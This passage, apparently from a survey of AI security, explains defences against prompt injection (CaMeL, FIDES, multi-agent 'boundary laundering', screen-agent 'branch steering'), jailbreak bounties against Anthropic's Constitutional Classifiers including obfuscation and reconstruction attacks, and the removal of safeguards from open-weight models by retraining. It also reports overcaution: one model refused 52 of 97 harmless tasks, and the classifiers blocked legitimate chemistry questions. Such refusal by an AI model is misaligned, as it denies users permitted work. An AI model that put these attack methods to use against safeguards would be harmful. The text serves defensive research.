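Later tests by other researchers confirmed the protection but found a greater loss of completed tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a language model that rewrites its injections after learning only whether the last ones worked. PIGuard, a filter that detects injected text, had stopped every fixed attack on agents running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks got past it. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten overall. Its protection doesn't depend on how an injection is worded, so rewording one doesn't help the attacker when the policies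 are right. But CaMeL also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

Part of that loss comes from requests that tell the agent to do whatever some document says, such as working through an online to-do list. CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before the list is read, so it can't plan for these tasks. They are also the tasks on which an ordinary agent is most vulnerable. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open, and found that the fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 43% of the time when the user had specified everything and 88% of the time when the user had told the agent to follow a document.

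CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for more capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program, so unlike an ordinary agent, it can't add an extra step when it discovers it needs one.

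The same paper suggests that AgentDojo's attacks are becoming too easy to resist for the benchmark to measure CaMeL's benefit. In a multi-agent version, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because adaptive attackers in a large public competition found successful injections against every leading model tested. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks.

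CaMeL also takes more time and computation. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that an agent running at GPT-4's speed could keep a user waiting more than ten seconds while it processes ten emails. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

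### The terms of the guarantee

Peters-Gill and colleagues formally define two properties that CaMeL is meant to guarantee. The first is control-flow integrity, a term from conventional computer security. It means that the agent's tool use stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, such as whether it books a hotel when the plan requires a rating above 4, but it can't add a branch. The second property is that every tool call complies with a given security policy.

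Unlike the proofs for image classifiers, this guarantee depends partly on a policy that somebody has to write. If the policy is empty, only control-flow integrity remains, and that doesn't stop the attacker from getting Bob's document.

Even with good policies, CaMeL doesn't protect the text an agent writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email today's schedule to the boss. An injection in the calendar can't make the agent do anything else, but it can change what the email says. Summaries can mislead the user in the same way. Tallam and Miller describe a document containing a planted instruction to forward it to an outside address. The agent never follows the instruction but may repeat it in the summary, and the user may then forward the document themselves.

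CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. If someone pastes text from a malicious website into a request, the privileged model reads that text as part of the request. CaMeL doesn't defend against jailbreaks either, because a request for help with a crime comes from the user, whose instructions the system is built to follow.

The policies are a burden because each tool needs one, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller expect this to produce duplicated and inconsistent rules with no central check. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged the burden in their own paper, where they also concluded that prompt injection is not yet solved. They warned of user fatigue as well, in which people who face constant requests for approval start to approve everything, including the attacker's address. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admitted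 that he has trouble thinking through such policies.

CaMeL has two further gaps. A program can reveal a secret without breaking any policy, for example through how long it runs or whether it stops with an error. The existing code also doesn't fully deliver the design's guarantee, because the interpreter doesn't track everything it should. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, other researchers found that the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when untrusted data determined which value the program chose.

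### Simpler designs for narrower agents

Many agents don't need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's inventors, describe six design patterns for agents with limited jobs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they run on the current kind of language model.

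| Pattern | Restriction on the agent | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing by way of the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that document |
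| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the content of an action, unless a policy forbids it |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action, but not the reply |

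The last pattern deals with manipulation by the user, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system first turns the customer's request into a database search for current offers. It then deletes the request, so the model that writes the reply receives the offers but none of the customer's persuasion. This might have helped Anthropic's AI shopkeeper keep more of its stock, but it would also have made the shopkeeper worse at conversation.

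### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but companies increasingly divide work among several, with a coordinating agent that instructs specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. They built a system of three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to search a database and one to send messages, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

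The first two agents correctly handled the planted text as data, which their planning models never saw. The coordinator's program then put the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent treats messages from the coordinator as requests from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any such hierarchy of two or more agents, some request lets untrusted data change the plan, provided that a tool returns such data and users can ask an agent to fetch something and pass it on.

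The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter prevents the instruction from depending on any tool's results, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the values. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. With 949 test cases per model, zero successes are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.4%. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

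Agents that work through a screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with instructions for everything that might appear. These plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five tool calls for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

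It was also vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can't add steps to the plan but can disguise what is on the screen, so that the agent follows a branch meant for something else. In their example, the plan allows for closing a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on an advertisement made to look like one. Policies offer little protection here, because a click at a given point could log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues tested two kinds of cross-check on what the agent sees, designed attacks against both, and concluded that any such defence can only be probabilistic. Browser agents such as Atlas work through a screen, so some of the products that handle the most untrusted text are among the hardest to protect with CaMeL's method.

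### From research to products

CaMeL itself is still mostly a research design. The security company Sophos wrote in the first half of 2026 that no production-grade implementation existed. Researchers are still extending the design. For example, *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it.

The most similar system in a commercial product is Microsoft's FIDES, which is based on Costa, Köpf and colleagues' *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and labels data in a similar way. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planning model choose one action at a time. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on.

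The announcement describes an attack on an agent that handles bug reports for a software project. A public report contains a hidden instruction to post the project's secret files as a comment. If the model follows the instruction and opens the files, FIDES marks their contents as private and then blocks the agent from posting anything in public without a person's approval. By default, the main model wouldn't have seen the hidden instruction, because FIDES replaces untrusted text with a reference and has a quarantined model read the text instead.

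The same labels can prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see it yet, has written to ask about the figures. Once the agent has read both messages, only someone who sent or received both may read what it writes next. Only Alex qualifies, so the agent can't reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on the preview, the agent could reply to him automatically.

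Microsoft argues that human approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance", and that labels let the system ask for it only when it matters. How often the system asks depends on the labels, and the experimental version of FIDES has a risky default. Microsoft acknowledges that it treats data as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label the source, and has asked developers whether this should change. FIDES can also be too strict, because one untrusted message makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted until the developer removes that message. A separate trial version in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, an agent for programmers, enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools.

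## Constitutional Classifiers: filters trained to block dangerous requests

CaMeL doesn't stop a chatbot from telling a user how to make a nerve agent. To block that answer, a developer needs software that recognises dangerous text. Anthropic writes rules in ordinary English, has language models generate many examples from them, and trains classifiers on the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first version.

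Constitutional Classifiers were designed to stop universal jailbreaks, defined as techniques that work on the vast majority of questions in a field and produce detailed answers. The intended threat is a non-expert trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Making one takes many steps, and a non-expert can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so an occasional successful jailbreak is of little use. A trained chemist who is missing one step might need only one answer, so a test for universal jailbreaks doesn't measure protection against that chemist.

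### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic calls the rules a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons restricts information about acquiring, producing and dispersing the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also lists permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an account for general readers, gives the example that the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

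A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers on every listed subject. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a dangerous question in another language or inside a role-play. They also used a model to generate new attacks for the training data of the system that later faced human attackers.

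The examples of permitted subjects also helped the classifiers catch attacks, improving robustness by more than 40%. The developer chooses the score at which a classifier blocks, which must be high enough to let ordinary conversations through. If a classifier scores cooking questions as if they were about weapons, the developer has to set the blocking score so high that the classifier misses real attacks.

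The first version used two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned for the task. The input classifier checks the user's prompt for restricted subjects and for attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the model's answer is cut off.

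Chatbots show their text as they write it, so a filter that waited for the end would either delay every answer or act too late. But the opening of a harmful answer often looks harmless, and the training examples have labels only for whole answers. Sharma and colleagues therefore began by training the classifier on its estimate of harm at each token separately, then gradually switched to the highest estimate so far. The highest estimate matters in use because the system can't reverse a decision to stop. In a simulation on jailbreak attempts, the output classifier let harmful information through before stopping the answer in 1.17% of cases.

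### A bounty on ten questions

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. About 800 people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and Anthropic invited 405 and told them how the system worked. The researchers counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Over two months, these participants tried to find a single technique that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000.

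A language model graded the answers participants submitted. To make a rubric for each question, the researchers collected answers from a model without safeguards and listed the points those answers usually contained. A submitted answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. On one 12-point rubric that average was 9.2, so a participant needed five points. For most of the programme, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try again.

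None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining reports. At the half-score level, four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so a different set of ten questions could have produced a noticeably different result.

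Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated against the hours participants reported, and they warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

Grading was the weakest part of the test. Most of the best-scoring reports either replaced the dangerous question with a blander one or prompted very long answers that happened to touch on enough points in the rubric. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers far less useful than their scores suggested, which would make the classifiers look worse than they were. They accept that the rubrics may also have scored some answers too low.

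One other report did seem to pass on all ten, because a programming error let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. The researchers excluded the report because the classifier itself had worked, although the system had still shown participants text it should have blocked.

To relate the results to real harm, the paper uses a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. In this model, a step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. The best participant's record suggests that an attacker facing the classifiers would get full answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed answers for the rest, for an average success rate of 77% per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing the project falls from about 8% without the classifiers to about two in a million with them.

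Sharma and colleagues call this calculation an illustration. It leaves out that real attackers can repeat a failed step or ask a follow-up question, and it assumes that nobody has a universal jailbreak. An attacker with one that gave full detail would be back at 95% per step.

### A version that people could use

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. No company could sell a product that refused so often, so the bounty showed what the method could do when it didn't matter how often it refused honest users.

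Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system that covered only chemical weapons. It used smaller classifiers, more training data, a much longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. They tested it on about 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, including types of attack that they had kept out of the training data. Without classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude, and with classifiers 4.4% did. To count as a success, an answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in the unguarded model's answers, including at least two harmful ones, which was a lower standard than the bounty's.

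Holding back some attack types makes this a better test than most fixed lists, but it is still a fixed list. The human participants adapted to the classifiers, but they attacked the prototype. At the time of the paper, nobody had published a human test of the practical version.

In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the practical system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Running the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%.

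A working chemist would have found this system much more annoying than the 0.38-point average suggests. Claude already refused 3.6% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of a standard set of exam-style chemistry questions, but 26% of graduate-level questions that experts had written to be hard. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry and expect improvement.

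### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. Participants had a week to get the model to answer eight questions, one per level. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

Anthropic ruled that one of the four participants had found a universal jailbreak. It judged a second participant's jailbreak borderline because it had to be changed between questions and needed parts of the answer as input. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions but did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The distinction matters for measuring how reusable an attack is, but any of the four participants' methods could have given someone all eight answers. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

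Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, about as much as on the bounty, so extra effort doesn't explain the different outcome. Anthropic's estimate covers 339 participants, all of whom had passed at least one question. In total, nearly 14,000 people tried the system, so the challenge had a larger pool than the bounty from which a talented attacker could emerge.

Those attackers also got much more feedback. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was good enough, and they could keep trying, while the bounty allowed one retry. The classifiers were probably more lenient as well, since Anthropic's main aim before the challenge had been to make the prototype less strict. Anthropic doesn't separate these causes in its account.

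Anthropic argued that real attackers would find the task harder because they have no grader and would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they work. This argument is strong for non-experts. Anthropic also argued that it had left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly set off alarms and retrain the classifiers. That defense depends on noticing the attack, and a successful attack on a filter may set off no alarm. Anthropic's safeguards plan of May 2025 therefore listed the classifiers beside separate monitoring, access controls, a continuing bounty, intelligence on attackers and a procedure for rapid repairs.

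### Judging an answer together with its question

Further testing found two kinds of attack that worked against the separate input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier doesn't flag it. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found universal jailbreaks that used such methods. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, one of the government testers' discoveries led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability.

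These attacks also make the model less capable, because it has to work on the disguise as well as the task. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this with difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability even less.

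Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. A coded answer may look harmless on its own, but the question usually contains the key to the code. In a new bounty, participants found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak high-risk if it succeeds on more than five of eight target questions, again scoring at least half as much as the unguarded model on each. A universal jailbreak must succeed on all eight.

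Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the old design were universal by this rule, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. That design had survived thousands of hours in the first bounty, but Anthropic had since retrained the classifiers and set them to refuse very little. The two results are therefore consistent, but the first revealed little about how the design would perform at a setting that customers would accept.

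The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This first stage checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the better classifier. Because the first stage cannot refuse requests, it can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users. With this and other engineering improvements, the cost fell by a factor of 5.4, and participants found high-risk jailbreaks at the same rate as before.

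### Probes on the model's activations

The final version replaces the low-compute first stage with a probe, which needs even less compute. A probe is a very small classifier that reads a language model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes a token, and the model discards them after using them for the next step. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about Google's models, traces probes to 2016 work by Alain and Bengio, who used them to find out what information each layer of a trained network contains. Other researchers later turned probes into monitors.

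Anthropic's probe calculates one score per token:

z = w · a + b

- a is the list of activations for that token, from all the model's layers.
- w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.
- b is a constant. Training sets both w and b.
- z is the score. A higher score means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful.

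The score can jump on a single odd word, so during training the probe averages it over 16 tokens. A harmful answer can also open with harmless text, so Cunningham and colleagues weight the penalty at each position by e raised to the power of its averaged score, divided by the sum of these values over all positions. Suppose a harmful answer has only two positions, an opening with a score of −3 and a later passage with a score of 3. The opening gets about 0.25% of the weight and the later passage 99.75%, so the probe receives almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless answer, the same weighting heavily penalizes any position with a high score, which is appropriate because one high score is enough to stop the answer.

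Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. On recorded jailbreaks, the probe performed nearly as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

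Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. This is some evidence against a shared blind spot, the main worry about layered defences. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. The theorem about filters weaker than the model also does not apply to a probe, because a probe uses the model's own computation.

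In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

### Results of the January 2026 version

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Cost relative to the old design |
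|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the practical system of 2025.

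Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% came from 5,000 conversations in the earlier study and the 0.05% from a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different classifiers and restricted subjects. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the old design on production traffic, they got 0.073%, so the comparable drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. It stops one query in 2,000, and some of those may be real attempts at misuse, in which case the false positive rate is below 0.05%.

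Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no universal one. Anthropic describes the system as its most robust so far, with the lowest rate of successful attacks. But one jailbreak is too few to estimate that rate precisely. If attempts were independent, one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the old design's 0.019. Before the last two bounties, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample rubrics and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, which makes the results harder to compare. The combined record of the three newer systems, eight high-risk jailbreaks in almost a million attempts, is better evidence that they improved on the old one.

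### What a failed search can establish

A search that finds no universal jailbreak limits how easy one could have been for those participants to find. If participants like these found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 1,736 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about one per 580 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 580 hours in a week and a half. That much work is a serious obstacle for a teenager acting alone, but a criminal group or a government could do it easily.

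Even that limit applies only to attackers like those in the bounty. Participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some using substantial effort and automated tools. The AI Security Institute later defeated Constitutional Classifiers with a fully automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks.

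Anthropic has since measured how much its own bounties miss. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company may need to stop attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can simulate, including state-sponsored teams. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that would find more than all its bounty participants combined. By October it had an automated system, which it compared with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

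According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, participants in one of those bounties spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anyone who judged the classifiers by those 430 hours would have greatly overestimated their robustness. The comparison measures severity question by question, so it doesn't show how many of the automated finds were universal. But an outside attacker with a capable model could presumably build something similar, and a bounty that relies on people's spare time no longer represents what such an attacker could do.

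Hours are also hard to compare between testers. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the AI Security Institute, uses time as a measure but calls it rough. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), he described two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with a public attack and needed more than seven hours for the second. Seven hours is a tiny fraction of 1,736, but the seven hours were worked by full-time specialists with two years' practice, while a bounty's total combines the hours of experts and newcomers.

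Davies regarded the change as real progress and credited it mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, because more capable models were only slightly more robust. But the investment is narrow, and one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse took about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A result for Constitutional Classifiers likewise applies only to the subjects in the constitution.

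Within those limits, the bounties provide useful evidence. Several well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers were absent from the successful reports in the first bounty, so copying an attack from the internet was no longer enough. The tests also led to repairs. Anthropic can update a filter quickly because it can generate new training examples from revised rules, as it did for Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier blocked one disputed technique more than 99% of the time.

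Even long testing on a test system cannot show that a filter is running everywhere it should be. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, the company had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months for exchanges between Claude and contractors. An attacker among those contractors would not have needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers.

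Anthropic now also has Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after it responds, a method described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the January 2026 classifiers refuse, which would be too high for blocking answers but is tolerable for choosing which conversations to review. Since June 2026, the assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

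## Open-weight models: safeguards that must survive retraining

Classifiers, conversation reviews and account bans like Anthropic's don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded model, and a later fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that direct access to a model's weights (its parameters) lets people remove its safety features.

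Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Yet developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. To show that an open-weight model is safe, a developer also has to test the versions that other people could make from it. The developer can try to show that even a retrained version couldn't cause severe harm, or that retraining is too difficult for most attackers.

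### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took the first approach in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which were probably better than most attackers'.

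The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. It ended up refusing almost none and kept its general abilities, so the rest of the argument couldn't rely on refusals. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology version beat human experts on written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model had scored zero on this test because it refused to answer. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. The retrained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of four biology tests and worse on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as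 o3 on average, and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model scored below o3 on every test and couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching a downloaded program for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

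OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the release decision:

1. Could attackers retrain the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity? In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.
2. Would the release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

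OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach High. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most evaluations. The company released gpt-oss.

This test gives much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it assumes the attacker has removed the safeguards. But it gives only a lower limit on what attackers could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that someone could train the model further on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Their comparison with other open models was cautious, because they didn't retrain those models and so probably underestimated them. The test also used the methods of 2025. People will still have copies of gpt-oss when better methods and tools exist, and OpenAI won't be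 able to undo the release.

The argument also works only while the model is weak enough. In July 2025, OpenAI had already treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued, even small open models might reach that level and developers would then need new methods, such as stopping people from retraining a model for certain tasks.

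### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. This seems to have had little effect, since the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. A model can presumably learn most of a subject from half the usual data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to remove nearly all of the relevant material from the training data. Refusal training and similar methods suppress knowledge that the model still has, and attackers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of retraining, where a step is one update of the model's parameters. A model never trained on the material would have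 to learn it from scratch.

The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. It keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. More than 91% of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and removes those it scores as dangerous.

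Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, including many harmless ones. This removed about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. A looser version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of that data.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right on the original test, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that didn't show the choices together. On that version, the filtered models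 did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Retraining on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, which matters because a company can accidentally weaken ordinary safeguards when it adapts a model to its own documents.

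Even so, the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which almost any attacker could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues agree that this isn't much in absolute terms. They think good training data may be the greater obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. How much data a real attacker would need is unknown.

Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. An attacker could supply similar information from a web search. The researchers reply that such an attacker could read the search results without the model. That reply works well for a fact stated in one abstract, but less well for a plan that combines findings from many papers.

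Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, reduced this problem. Circuit breaking is further training that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text, so the model was less able to use the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

### Independent retests of tamper resistance

O'Brien and colleagues published the *Deep Ignorance* models for this kind of research. In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues reported a later attack on them in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. It raised the strictly filtered model's WMDP-Bio score to 60% in about 126 steps at the fastest setting they tried. Nine other defences, tested on a different model, lasted 20 to 66 steps at that setting. This attack differed from the original one, so its 126 steps aren't directly comparable with the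 original 10,000, but the difference shows how much a resistance figure depends on the attack.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues preprocessed the models before retraining them. The preprocessing takes little compute, needs no data and doesn't change a model's answers, but it can make later retraining faster or slower. The table gives average accuracy after 293 steps.

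| Model | Questions used for retraining | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
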